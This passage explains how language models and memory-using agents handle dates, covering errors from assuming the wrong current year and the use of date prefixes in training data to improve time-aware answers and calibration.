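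An error about the current year can also affect the search. If a user asks Niksarli and Baheti's agent about a diet they mentioned "last spring", the agent has to turn that phrase into dates. If it uses 2024 as the current year when it is 2026, it will search the wrong spring, even if the records are accurate. Stating the current date in the prompt may not fully correct this, just as it did not fully correct the small OLMo 2 model's verb tenses.

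### Putting the dates into training instead

The other outside aid is to add dates to the documents a model learns from, as Dhingra and colleagues did with their year prefixes. Unlike a memory store, this changes the learned knowledge itself, so it can help with facts that nobody has entered in a store. *DeclineCraft* (2026) notes that this training also improved calibration on future facts, meaning that the model's confidence better matched its accuracy.

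In dated training, the prefix doesn't record when the model trained on the document or when the fact stopped being true. The model still has no facts from after the end of training and has to be told the present year. When a fact changes, developers have to train the model again, whereas with a store they only have to add a record.

A publication date could still help with as-of queries, because it shows what people were writing at the time. Accounts of the Enigma codebreaking would mostly be dated from the 1970s onwards, so a model asked to continue a text marked "1960" might correctly leave the codebreaking out. Dhingra and colleagues tested facts whose changes usually become public immediately, so their results don't show whether this would work.
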